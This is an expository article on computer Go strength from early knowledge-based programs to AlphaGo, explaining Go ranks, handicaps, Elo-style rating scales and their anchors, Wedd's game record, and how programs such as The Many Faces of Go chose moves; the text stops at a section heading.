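# Computer Go strength from knowledge-based programs through Monte Carlo tree search to AlphaGo

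## The game of Go, its ranks, and why computers found it hard

Computer Go is the area of artificial intelligence research that deals with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that originated in China roughly four thousand years ago. Programmers began working on the problem in the 1960s, and for about forty years ordinary club players could beat their programs. In the years after 2006, a new search method raised programs to the level of strong amateurs, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals in the world. Researchers have since used this record to study whether AI advances steadily or in jumps, and how much of an advance comes from faster computers. Answering both questions requires knowing how strong the programs were at each date, and the traditional unit of strength in Go, the handicap stone, comes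 directly from the rules.

### The rules

Players take turns placing one stone on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 intersections where stones can go. Black moves first. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them and take them off the board. Each player tries to surround more empty area, called territory, than the other.

Capture depends on liberties, the empty points next to a stone along the lines. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge, and two in the corner. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a string and share their liberties; diagonal neighbours don't count. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing string, they remove the whole string from the board as prisoners. Players may not make a move that leaves their own stones without liberties unless it captures opposing stones.

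That last restriction leads to the distinction between living and dead groups, which accounts for most of the game's difficulty. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. White would have to fill both to capture the group, but the first stone would have no liberties and capture nothing, so the move is illegal. The group is "alive", or safe for the rest of the game. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is normally "dead". Players leave it on the board and play elsewhere because both can see that it has no escape. But two opposing groups that both lack two eyes may race to capture each other, or end in a standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own group.

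Another rule, ko, stops players from endlessly capturing and recapturing a single stone. After such a capture, the opponent must play at least one move elsewhere before taking back.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. They remove dead stones as prisoners, and each player scores one point for every empty point of territory and one for every prisoner. In the 9×9 example in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, Black has 15 points of territory and one prisoner, White has 17 points of territory, and White wins by one point. Black moves first, an advantage worth about 7 points, so in an even game White receives about that many points in compensation, called komi. Tournaments often set komi at 7.5 to rule out draws.

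Go can also be played on smaller boards with the same rules. Beginners learn on 9×9, and programmers have used it as a smaller version of the problem. A game between people lasts about 60 moves on 9×9 and 250 on the full board, according to the survey *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001).

### Ranks and handicap stones

Go's handicap system is unusually good at giving unequal players a close game. The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap between them. Amateur ranks are based on this gap, with one rank worth about one stone. On the scale in the British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps*, a novice starts at about 35 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as the player improves. The next rank up is 1 dan, after which the numbers rise, and 7 dan is typically the highest an amateur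 holds.

A 1 dan player is three ranks weaker than a 4 dan, so the 1 dan places three stones on the board before White's first move. A 4 kyu places seven against the same opponent, because there are three ranks from 4 dan to 1 dan, one from 1 dan to 1 kyu, and three from 1 kyu to 4 kyu. With the right handicap, each side should win about half the time. When the gap is a single rank, the weaker player takes Black and gives no komi. Players seldom use a handicap of more than nine stones.

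Handicaps made it possible to compare programs with human players long before programs could play them on equal terms. A program that wins half its games against a professional when given nine stones is about nine ranks weaker. A single win at nine stones is much weaker evidence, and much of the historical record consists of single wins.

Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9 (written 1p to 9p), with far smaller steps. The British Go Association equates 1p with an amateur 7 dan, and 9p with the level an amateur 9 dan would have if one existed. The eight steps from 1p to 9p therefore cover about two stones, or a quarter of a stone each. Bouzy and Cazenave, however, equate 1p with an amateur 5 dan. Amateur ranks also differ between countries and between internet servers, so a claim that a program "reached 3 dan" is incomplete unless it specifies the ranking system. Elo ratings,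 which use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often each will win, allow finer distinctions but also have calibration problems.

Strength on the small 9×9 board does not carry over to the full board. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that a program won an even 9×9 game against a top professional in July 2010. On the full board, programs of that period were beating professionals when given a handicap of six or seven stones.

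### Game-tree search, and why it worked in chess

The strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello all relied on game-tree search. The program builds a branching tree of positions by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. The game is usually still undecided at that depth, so the program scores the positions there with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that the opponent will choose moves that lead to the lowest score and that the program itself will choose moves that lead to the highest. It plays the legal move that ends up with the best score.

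The number of positions a search must evaluate grows exponentially with its depth. If b moves are available at every turn, a search d turns deep ends in bᵈ positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of ten moves a turn, where there are 10,000 positions to evaluate four turns ahead and a million six turns ahead.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work of a search without changing its result. Suppose a program has found that move A secures a score of 3, and the first reply it tries against move B leaves it with a score of 1. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most 1, and the program drops B without examining the other replies. If the program examines the best moves first, the number of final positions falls to roughly the square root of the full count, which doubles the depth it can reach in the same time.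 Bouzy and Cazenave called alpha-beta the "cornerstone" of game programming and added that Go programmers were still looking for an equivalent.

In chess the method had what it needed. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, which is manageable. A rough evaluation is also easy to come by, since the pieces differ in value and a player who has lost a queen for nothing is nearly always losing. As Cazenave, in *Strategic Evaluation in Complex Domains*, points out, simply adding up the material on each side gives a fast and useful estimate. Experiments had shown that chess programs play better the deeper they search, so faster hardware turned fairly directly into strength. IBM's Deep Thought examined about 500,000 positions a second in the late 1980s. Its successor Deep Blue, a massively parallel machine that still used alpha-beta, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in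 May 1997. (Accounts of its speed differ: Thompson and colleagues give 200 million positions a second, Bouzy and Cazenave around a billion.)

### Why the same method failed in Go

Go was hard for computers partly because it has so many possible moves. After one move by each side, chess allows 400 positions. Go allows about 130,000, since Black has 361 points to choose from and White then has 360. The gap narrows later in the game, but an average Go position still has over 200 possible moves, compared with 35 in chess. Looking four turns ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. With the effort a chess program needs to look six turns ahead, a Go program can look only four turns ahead. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) stated that a search over the whole board was "not possible in Go".

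The evaluation function was the worse problem. All stones have the same value, so a program can't judge a position by adding up material, and for much of the game both sides have nearly the same number of stones anyway. The obvious substitute is to count area. Bouzy and Cazenave describe the version that every new Go programmer thinks of first, which scores +1 for each black stone and each empty point whose neighbours are all black, −1 for the white equivalents, and 0 for everything else. This is quick to compute, but it is reliable only at the very end of a game. A program playing against itself needs about 720 moves to get there on the full board and 160 on 9×9. People stop at around 250 and 60, because by then they agree on who owns what.

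At move 250, the count is unreliable because it includes dead stones. If ten black stones are hopelessly trapped inside White's area, those ten points belong to White, but the count credits them to Black. That is an error of twenty points, even before considering the empty points around the stones. Games between good players are often decided by less than the komi, so an evaluation function that misjudges one group is of little use. Searching deeper with it mostly steers the program towards positions that it has misjudged.

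Programmers tried to write rules for recognising dead groups, with partial success. In Indigo, Bouzy's own program, a group counted as dead only if it had too few eyes, too little open space around it, no friendly group to link up with, and no neighbouring enemy group that it could hope to overcome. Each of these conditions is hard to check. Whether two strings can connect may depend on who moves first, and finding out takes a local search. Whether a group can overcome its neighbour depends on the neighbour's eyes and liberties, so the status of one group depends on the status of the next. The answer may not become clear on the board until dozens of moves later. In chess, the evaluation function is a quick step at the bottom of the search. In Go it had to contain searches itself, which made it slow as well as unreliable and left time to evaluate fewer positions.

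Bouzy and Cazenave compared games to examine how much of the failure was due to the number of moves and how much to evaluation. They used rough estimates by the games researcher Victor Allis of how many positions each game can reach and how large a tree one would need to solve it outright.

| Game | Reachable positions | Tree needed to solve it | Best program against best humans, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
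| Checkers | 10¹⁷ | 10³² | Stronger |
| Othello | 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁸ | Stronger |
| 9×9 Go | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁸⁵ | Much weaker |
| Chess | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹²³ | At least equal |
| Go-moku (five in a row), 15×15 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | Solved |
| Go, 19×19 | 10¹⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ | Much weaker |

Programs were weaker at larger games, except in the 9×9 Go and go-moku rows. 9×9 Go is a smaller search problem than chess by either measure, yet programs still played it poorly. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that the difficulty lay in evaluation. They rejected the objection that 9×9 Go had attracted less work than chess, but they did not test it, and they acknowledged that 9×9 competitions were scarce. The objection is probably partly right, but alpha-beta was a mature technique by then and anyone could apply it to the small board, so the missing evaluation function seems the better explanation for 9×9. On 19×19, programs faced both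 a larger search and the evaluation problem, and solving only one might not have been enough.

### The record in outline

The mathematician I. J. Good anticipated the problem in 1965, when he wrote that the principles of good play were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". The dates below come from the British Go Association.

Up to 2006, Go programs were weak. One written in London by 1973 played at about 20 to 25 kyu, little better than a beginner. As late as 1998, very strong players could beat programs even after giving them a handicap of 25 to 30 stones, partly because the players knew each program's weaknesses.

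Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, estimates who is ahead in a position by playing many fast games from it to the end, where a simple count can determine the winner. Programs improved quickly. In 2008, a program running on an 800-node supercomputer beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 another program beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap.

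Progress then slowed. A program beat a top professional with a three-stone handicap in June 2013, but it is unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibition games. The matches of the German champion Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, are a firmer reference point because he played without a handicap. He won matches against leading programs in 2014 and again in October 2015, losing the first game each time by 1.5 points.

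That same October, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, 5–0, also without a handicap. DeepMind did not announce the match until January 2016. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March.

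## Rating scales for Go programs and how far they can be compared

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in the same month that Dickhut beat Zen, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. How much stronger AlphaGo was than Zen depends on the rating scale. The published figures come from five rating systems, each with its own players, reference point and unit. They also come from a record of games between programs and people that begins in the 1980s. Converting a figure from one scale to another can introduce an error of several ranks.

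### The Elo formula

Most of these systems use some version of the Elo formula, which comes from chess. It takes the difference D between two players' ratings and predicts the probability P that the higher-rated player wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a gap of 400 Elo points makes the odds ten to one, so the stronger player wins 91% of games. The figure is 79% for a gap of 230 points and 64% for a gap of 100.

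When rating gaps add, the odds of winning multiply. If A beats B at four to one and B beats C at four to one, the formula implies that A beats C at sixteen to one. This lets a rating list rank players who have never faced each other, but Go programs often violate the assumption that odds multiply in this way.

Predictions depend only on the differences between players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Whoever runs a list therefore has to fix the rating of some player, called the anchor. A program's ratings on two lists with different anchors can differ by any amount, even if both lists give the same predictions about who would win.

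### Ranks and ratings for people

KGS is an online Go server where programs can play people and so earn a rank on a human scale, from 30 kyu to 9 dan. According to KGS's *Rating System*, the server computes a rank from all the ranked games a player has finished in the previous 180 days, counting only full-board games with a handicap of six stones or fewer. It does not compute ranks for professionals, who keep the title their professional organisation awarded.

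The formula in KGS's *Rating System Math* has the same form as Elo's but uses ranks instead of points. Player A beats player B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(k(R_B − R_A))), where R_A and R_B are the two ranks and k determines how much difference one rank makes. The system's designer, wms, wrote in *Oddities in KGS ranking system* that it treats all ranks as stable. In effect, it rates a player who takes a break as if they improved along with their former opponents.

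KGS anchors its ranks to a group of regular players with steady results. It gives each of them a fixed rank, computes everyone's rank from game results, and then shifts the whole list until the anchors' average computed rank equals the average of their fixed ranks. KGS now keeps their names secret. According to KGS's *Anchors*, when the anchors knew who they were, they played fewer rated games and picked days when they were playing their best. Replacing an anchor moves everybody's rank slightly. KGS does not tie its ranks to any national system.

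The European Go Federation (EGF) rates tournament players in points. An average 1 dan has about 2,100 and each amateur rank is worth 100, so a 6 dan has 2,600 and a 20 kyu has 100. Professional ranks start at 2,700 for 1p and rise by 30 points each to 2,940 for 9p. These points look like Elo points but are not, and *Elo Win Probability Calculator* notes that they need converting. In the formula that EGF publishes, leaving out a small correction, the weaker player wins with probability 1 / (e^(D/a) + 1), where D is the rating difference. The value of a falls from 200 for beginners to 70 for the strongest players, because strong players are more consistent. The formula therefore gives a beginner a 37.8% chance of beating someone 100 points stronger, and a player rated 2,700 a 19.3% chance.

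The correction offsets deflation. Improving players take points from established ones, which over the years would push everyone's rating down. The EGF therefore makes the two players' expected scores add up to 0.984 instead of 1, so every game adds a fraction of a point to the system. It chose the figure to keep ratings balanced among dan players. Ratings can drift even in a regularly maintained system with thousands of human players, and lists with a few dozen programs are more prone to it.

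### Ratings for programs and professionals

CGOS, the Computer Go Server, admits only programs. According to *CGOS Bot Operators Community*, operators run the programs on their own hardware, and each program has 15 minutes in total for a full-board game. The rating scale's anchor is GNU Go, a free knowledge-based program, rated 1,800 points in the CGOS setup instructions.

Hiroshi Yamashita, who maintains the CGOS server, plotted its highest rating over time in *CGOS max rating graph* (2020). He described slow progress from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump on the full board once programs adopted deep learning in 2016. But CGOS was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph cannot show whether programs improved suddenly or gradually in the years just before AlphaGo. The server also came back with a shorter time limit, 15 minutes instead of 20.

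Professionals have a separate rating list, Go Ratings, run by Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone. Ordinary Elo systems adjust a player's rating slightly after each result and don't revise earlier ratings. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* instead treats each player's strength as a curve over time and looks for the curves that best fit all the games together. A result this year can thus change the estimate of how strong someone was last year. The method has trouble with long-term change. When a reader asked why the top player's rating kept rising over the decades, Coulom replied that the model assumes that players on average make no progress. A rating of 2,900 may therefore stand for different levels of play in different decades.

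In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) built a separate scale to rate AlphaGo. They ran a tournament, with about five seconds per move, between five other programs and two versions of AlphaGo, one running on a single machine and a "distributed" one running on many. They added ten games between Fan Hui and the distributed version, and anchored the scale at Fan Hui's professional rating of 2,908. The distributed version was rated 3,140, the single-machine version 2,890, and GNU Go 431.

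The paper by Silver and colleagues prints the Elo formula with e as the base instead of 10. With that formula, a gap of 230 points would give the stronger player a 64% chance of winning. But the paper equates 230 points with 79%, which requires base 10, so its ratings are evidently ordinary Elo points.

Those ten games are the only direct link between people and programs on this scale. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0 and five faster, informal games 3–2. Eight wins in ten corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, close to the published 232. But with so few games, the true winning rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%, a gap of between about zero and almost 500 points. Since Fan Hui is the anchor, this uncertainty affects every program equally. If he had won four games instead of two, all the programs, including GNU Go, would have dropped by roughly 170 points, and the gaps between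 them would have stayed the same. Comparisons between programs on DeepMind's scale are therefore more reliable than comparisons between programs and professionals.

The even games between AlphaGo and the older programs also give only a weak estimate of the rating gap between them. Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495. Taken alone, that score implies a gap of 1,077 points, but one more loss would have cut it to 957, and a perfect score would have set no upper limit. To get closer results, DeepMind also entered Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi with four handicap stones and rated these versions as separate players. They were between the ordinary programs and AlphaGo in strength, and their games probably did more to determine the gap than the 495 even games did.

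### The same program on different scales

GNU Go is rated 1,800 on CGOS and 431 on DeepMind's scale. The versions differ slightly (3.7.10 and 3.8), but both ran at level 10, and nearly all of the 1,369-point difference comes from the choice of anchor. Fan Hui was rated 2,759 on the European list and 2,908 on the professional list, which differ in their units as well as their anchors.

Comparing ratings without accounting for their anchors gives absurd results. In January 2021 CGOS listed a 2018 version of Crazy Stone at 4,065, which looks far better than AlphaGo's 3,140. Subtracting 1,369 to align the GNU Go ratings on the two scales gives Crazy Stone 2,696, which is 444 points below AlphaGo. This comparison is more sensible but still unreliable, because Coulom had just connected a newer copy of Crazy Stone with the same neural network and hardware, and it had settled at 3,618. The same subtraction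 puts that copy 891 points below AlphaGo.

Ratings differ even between CGOS's own two lists. One is a running list updated after each game, and the other is computed from all the results together by a program called BayesElo. To make the running list match the BayesElo list, Yamashita once had to raise one program's rating by 568 points, from 3,102 to 3,670. By the Elo formula, a player with that advantage wins 96% of games. He also described how the running list compresses ratings at the top, with each new strongest program lowering the rating of the previous one. If a program rated 3,600 is alone at the top and a newcomer with a strength of 4,000 joins, the older program falls to about 3,550 and the newcomer settles at about 3,950.

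### What one rank is worth in points

Measuring progress in years usually requires converting between Elo points and ranks, but the conversion rate varies. Setting the European formula equal to the Elo formula makes one European rank worth about 17,400/a Elo points, where a is the European formula's parameter at the weaker player's level.

| European level | Chance of beating a player one rank stronger | Elo points in one rank |
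|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | 87 |
| 10 kyu | 33.9% | 116 |
| 5 kyu | 31.0% | 139 |
| 1 dan | 26.9% | 174 |
| 6 dan | 20.9% | 232 |
| 7 dan | 19.3% | 248 |

Silver and colleagues used about 230 Elo points for one KGS dan. This agrees well with the European figure for 6 dan, but it is too high for weaker players. Their own tournament results also point to a lower figure:

| Program | Highest KGS rank | Elo, even games | Elo with four stones | Gain per free move |
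|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 1,929 | 2,526 | 199 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 | 2,413 | 175 |
| Pachi | 2 dan | 1,298 | 1,756 | 153 |
| GNU Go | 5 kyu | 431 | – | – |

The last column needs explaining because four handicap stones are worth less than four ranks. Playing first without komi is worth about half a stone to Black, and each stone after the first adds a full free move. A handicap of n stones is therefore worth n − ½ stones, and the EGF's rating formula counts it the same way. In DeepMind's tournament, Black received the stones but still gave komi, which removed another half stone, so four stones were worth three free moves. Crazy Stone gained 597 points from them, or 199 per free move.

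All three values are below 230, and stronger programs gained more from a free move, as the European formula suggests. The KGS ranks give even lower figures. GNU Go and Crazy Stone are ten ranks apart on KGS and 1,498 points apart in the tournament, so one rank averages about 150 points. The European table implies about 1,730 points over the same ten ranks. The KGS figure is rough because each program's rank is the highest it reached, sometimes with a different version from the one DeepMind tested.

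A gap of 1,000 points equals 4.3 ranks if each rank is worth 230 points, and 6.7 ranks if each is worth 150. A figure near 200 or 230 seems better for programs around 6 dan or stronger, while around 5 kyu it should be closer to 140. There is little evidence for any figure above the top amateur level, because professional ranks are too narrow to help and hardly anyone has played enough handicap games against superhuman programs to measure the value of a stone at that level.

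The choice of unit can also change the shape of a graph. Suppose programs had improved by one rank a year, from 5 kyu to 6 dan. Their progress would be a straight line in ranks but would appear to accelerate in Elo points, because the yearly gain, using the European figures, would rise from 139 to 217 points. Grace (2013) makes the general point in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. In chess, for example, repeatedly doubling a program's speed makes the number of positions it examines grow exponentially, while its Elo rating rises linearly. A claim that Go programs suddenly began improving faster therefore needs to hold in stones as well as in Elo points.

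### Wedd's record of games against people

Neither CGOS nor KGS goes back to the 1980s, so most of the evidence for the longer history is in a table that Nick Wedd compiled on his website, computer-go.info. The table lists publicised games between people and leading programs, with the date, the person's rank, the handicap, the result and often the hardware.

Wedd turned the table into a graph of strength against time. In *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, he lists his assumptions. One stone is worth the same at all levels, and one amateur rank equals one stone. Professional ranks are a third of a stone apart, with 1p at 6⅓ dan and 9p at 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½. The EGF's scale puts 1p two-thirds of a rank higher and 9p at 9.4 dan, so an estimate based on games against professionals can shift by about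 half a stone depending on the conversion.

Wedd's worked example is HandTalk, the leading program of 1997. That November it played three inseis, trainee professionals in Taiwan whom Wedd counts as 6 dan. It received 11 stones in each game and won two of the three. Under the n − ½ rule, that handicap is worth 10½ ranks. Counting down from 6 dan, six ranks reach 1 kyu and the remaining 4½ reach 5½ kyu. Wedd gives 6 kyu, apparently because he subtracted the full 11 stones.

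The graph shows each game as a shaded band. HandTalk's two wins make it slightly unlikely that the program was weaker than 7 kyu, and its loss makes it slightly unlikely that it was stronger than 5 kyu. A single game is weak evidence because, at 230 points to a rank, a player who is one rank too weak for the handicap still wins about one game in five.

Wedd acknowledges several weaknesses in the data. The human ranks come from different countries and servers, and he treats them all alike. Some of the programs were a rank or so weaker than the best of their day. He also leaves out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, which excludes some of the programs' worst defeats.

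### Where a single number fails

In 1998 Martin Müller, a 5 dan, gave Many Faces of Go, one of the leading programs, 29 stones and won. Under Wedd's rules, that result puts the program at 24½ kyu or weaker, barely above a beginner. The same year Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu, beat HandTalk at a handicap that Wedd gives as 20 stones in his text but 17 in his table, where the 20-stone win is against another program, Go++. Even the smaller handicap would put HandTalk at 21½ kyu or weaker, 16 ranks below the estimate from its games with the inseis.

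Gailly had the commercial version of HandTalk, which may have been weaker than the tournament version. Wedd thinks it mattered more that Gailly had studied the program's mistakes over many games, and that a person who keeps playing the same program can improve their results by nine stones or more. The inseis had little experience of HandTalk. Both estimates are therefore correct, since HandTalk was around 5 or 6 kyu against strong players unfamiliar with it and around 20 kyu against someone who had studied its mistakes.

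Programs that use Monte Carlo methods are harder to exploit, because their play is partly random and the same trap does not always work twice. Even so, when MoGo played a group of professionals and strong amateurs in Taiwan in February 2009, each side won at least one game in several matches, and in all of these the human lost the first game and won the rest. Wedd suggests that the humans learned from the first game or from talking to the other players. Dickhut's two matches followed the same pattern, though two matches are weak evidence.

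Programs also have particular weaknesses against each other. The gap between the two copies of Crazy Stone came up in a discussion that began with *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita, 2021), which announced a new release of the server's software. Coulom estimated that ratings had drifted by about 450 points in three years. He suspected that the older Monte Carlo programs had served as intermediate opponents, which beat GNU Go easily and lost easily to programs with neural networks. Once most of them had left the server, the newer programs' ratings could no longer rise as far above the anchor's.

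Yamashita had seen something similar in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman professional in his list, had a rating of 1,578 from all her games and 1,286 excluding her games against other women. Women and men seldom played each other, so few results linked their ratings. He thought the same had happened on CGOS, where programs from successive periods had played few games against one another. Treating the two copies of Crazy Stone as one player did not fix the list, and Coulom concluded that the Elo model was "too wrong for this data".

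David Wu, the developer of the open-source program KataGo, pointed to weaknesses in the programs themselves, such as misjudging ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a string diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every move. A single stone in the far corner can decide whether the chase succeeds. Neural networks that learned without human knowledge often misjudge this, and a short search may not correct them. Coulom found that a version of Crazy Stone running only 15 playouts per move had twice beaten the much stronger Leela Zero through nearly the same ladder.

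Wu's other example is a complicated opening called the flying dagger. Depending on the two programs' preferences, up to perhaps 30% of their games may enter it, and one program may then make the same mistake every time. The match result then reflects that one opening more than general strength. Wu proposed starting games from positions in human professional games, with each program playing both colours. He expected this to help with openings but not with ladders.

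DeepMind's tournament, whose published ratings were fitted to all the pairings together, has a milder version of the problem. By those ratings, single-machine AlphaGo should have won 89% of its games against Crazy Stone and 94% against Zen when giving each program four handicap stones, but it won 77% and 86%.

Ratings fail most clearly with programs trained solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries have beaten KataGo even when it was playing at superhuman strength, yet weak amateurs can beat them, and KataGo beats those amateurs. No three ratings can represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. KataGo's rating still predicts its results well against ordinary opponents, but it may not against an opponent that looks for weaknesses.

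When program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, ratings also depend on which programs are on the server. Brian Lee illustrated this in the CGOS discussion with rock, paper, scissors. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper, and two always play scissors. Rock wins two of its three pairings and paper wins only one, so rock gets the higher rating, although neither strategy is better. Lee cited a DeepMind method that gives duplicates less weight, so that the two scissors programs together count as much as rock or paper alone.

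### Time limits, hardware and relatives

A program's rating depends on its hardware and thinking time. Silver and colleagues compared several policy networks, which suggest moves, with the one AlphaGo used in its matches. When both networks simply played their preferred move, the most accurate one won 69% of games against the match network, an advantage of about 140 Elo points. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, a deficit of about 510 points, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, which left time for far fewer evaluations.

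DeepMind ignored time differences when it added Fan Hui's games to the results of a tournament played at five seconds per move. He had an hour plus extra periods in the formal games, which he lost 5–0, and only 30-second periods in the informal games, two of which he won. By contrast, when the EGF rates human players, it excludes fast games because their results are less consistent, and it gives shorter tournament games less weight.

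Hardware varies even more. Wedd's record includes a 2014 event at which programs ran on two-core laptops, and AlphaGo's match a year later, which it played on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. In March 2008 MoGo played three 9×9 games against the professional Catalin Taranu and won only the one in which its 256-core machine worked. A graph of these results over time reflects both better programs and more powerful computers, in proportions that change from one event to the next.

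Playing mainly against its own earlier versions can also inflate a program's rating. If each new version beats the previous one 75% of the time, it gains 191 points, and ten such steps add up to 1,910. But a new version may win partly by exploiting mistakes that only its predecessor makes, and that part of the gain disappears against other opponents. Silver and colleagues guarded against this in training by drawing opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions. Even so, beating an earlier network did not translate into a stronger full program. Their policy network trained through self-play won more than 80% of games against the network it started from, but AlphaGo played better with the original network.

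Distributed AlphaGo's rating of 3,140 also depends on games against a related program. It won every game against other developers' programs, which shows only that the gap was large. The exact figure comes from its 77% score against single-machine AlphaGo and from its ten games with Fan Hui. The inflation is probably small here, because the two versions differed in hardware rather than training and the games with Fan Hui provide an outside check. It could be larger for later programs that improved through long series of self-play versions and played few or no games against outsiders.

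## Knowledge-based programs before 2006

GNU Go, the anchor on CGOS and the weakest program in DeepMind's tournament, is a knowledge-based program. It chooses moves using handwritten patterns and rules, and small searches to work out the results of local fights. It doesn't play random games to the end to see who wins. Until 2006, the leading programs on the full board all worked roughly this way.

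### From Zobrist to HandTalk

Albert Zobrist wrote what was probably the first Go program in 1968, according to the British Go Association, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. (D. Lefkovitz had apparently written one by 1960, but little information about it survives.) Zobrist's program relied mainly on an influence function. Each stone adds a value to the points around it, positive for one colour and negative for the other, which weakens with distance. The total at each point estimates which player controls it. The program could just beat a beginner.

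A program can't determine from influence alone whether a stone is about to die, and the next programs tried to reason about that. Jon Ryder's 1971 program still lost to a novice. Jon Diamond's London program, which played at 20 to 25 kyu, was probably the first to use alpha-beta search. In 1972, Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox began work on a program that beat a 22 kyu player. It looked ahead only to pursue particular goals. Bouzy and Cazenave credit Wilcox with shifting the analysis from single stones to groups and zones of the board. His later program, Nemesis, was the first to enter a tournament for human players.

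The next advance was heavy use of patterns, as in Mark Boon's Goliath. Goliath won the Ing Cup, the main international computer Go tournament, every year from 1989 to 1991. Chen Zhixing's HandTalk, later renamed Goemate, won four of the five cups from 1993 to 1997. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go won in 1998, and Michael Reiss's Go++ won in 1999 under the name Go4++.

These programs were much better than Zobrist's but still weaker than a good club player. Many Faces had a rank of 13 kyu in the United States in 1993. HandTalk played at about 5 or 6 kyu in its 1997 games against inseis. It also earned a Japanese 3 kyu diploma. GNU Go peaked at 5 kyu on KGS, where ranks are harder to reach than Japanese ones.

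Martin Müller, the amateur who beat Many Faces after giving it 29 stones, compared top programs' games from three periods in *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* (Müller, 2001). The 1988 programs had little knowledge beyond how to surround territory and capture stones. By 1994 the winning programs had more knowledge of attack and defence, and a typical game ended with a large margin because one side had lost a group. Go4++ then won often with only moderate fighting skill by taking territory efficiently, even if it gave up a few small groups. By 2000 most top programs avoided fights, and Go4++ lost the deciding game of that year's Mind Sports Olympiad by half a point. Müller warned that this peaceful style hid much of Go's difficulty, because a program could do well against other programs without being able to handle the positions a strong human opponent would create.

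### How The Many Faces of Go chose a move

Most commercial programmers kept their methods secret, but *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) describes about 30,000 lines of code that Fotland wrote part time over ten years. Before considering any move, the program built up a description of the position from small features to large ones.

The program first analysed strings, keeping a list of each string's liberties and neighbouring enemy strings and updating it whenever a stone was placed or captured. A local search then determined whether the opponent could capture the string. The defence succeeded if the string reached five liberties or two eyes. The program then marked the string as captured, threatened or OK.

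Next the program looked for links between strings of the same colour. Two strings had a possible connection if a liberty of one lay in a straight line from a stone of the other, at most three points away. The program graded each connection on a scale from already cut to solidly connected. It also estimated how many eyes each enclosed or partly enclosed area would yield if the owner moved first, if the opponent moved first, and if the opponent moved twice in a row. The last case matters because a player may ignore a local threat to make a bigger move elsewhere. Recognising eyes took 2,400 lines of code, and Fotland wrote that he would use patterns instead if he started again.

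Connected strings formed groups. A group's strength depended on its eyes, where it could make more, and whether it had room to escape. The program used this strength in an influence function like Zobrist's, in which each stone's influence was inversely proportional to distance. Stones in strong groups had more influence, and dead stones had negative influence, which strengthened the opponent's claim to the area. The program used the result to give every point a value between +1 and −1, depending on how firmly each side controlled it, and added these values to score the whole board.

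The program looked for moves only after this. A strategy routine first worked out the phase of the game and who was ahead. When the program led by more than 40 points, it spent extra moves securing big captures, and when it was more than 20 points behind, it tried unsound invasions. The routine also marked large groups, and groups that kept enemy stones apart, as urgent to save or capture. If the program found a reasonable urgent move, it considered nothing else.

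Otherwise the candidates came from three sources. About 200 rules suggested moves such as extending along an edge, cutting two groups apart or running with a weak one. A library of standard corner openings contained more than 36,000 moves. The third source was a library of several hundred patterns, each covering an 8×8 area and specifying which points had to be black, white or empty. Each pattern had a short sequence of moves attached and could include further conditions, such as a certain stone being alive.

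Matching 1,000 patterns against every point of the board, in eight orientations and with both colours, would take over five million comparisons. Fotland reduced the work by indexing the patterns and rechecking only the area around the last move, and his program spent 1.5% of its time on matching.

The program tried out each candidate move or sequence and scored the resulting position. If a group was still unsettled, the program first added moves to save or kill it until the position was quiet, because the score was unreliable in the middle of a fight. It also gave the side with the initiative a bonus of up to seven points, which fell to one by move 220. It then played the candidate with the best score. In all, it examined fewer than 100 positions, while a chess program on a personal computer examined about 100,000.

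Other programs had similar parts but differed in how many moves they considered and how much they searched. Bouzy and Cazenave report that Go4++ tried about 40 candidate moves, scored the position after each and played the best one. HandTalk considered only about four and searched very little. Ken Chen's Go Intellect had around 20 move generators and a coordinator that combined their recommendations. If one move scored well above the rest and passed a check for obvious errors, the program played it without looking ahead.

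GNU Go was first released in 1989, and its code was available to everybody. *The Computer Go Ladder*, an informal contest in which authors challenged one another's programs, ranked it third on the full board, behind Many Faces and Peter Woitke's GoAhead. HandTalk and Go4++ were not on the ladder.

### Sound local judgements and a wrong total

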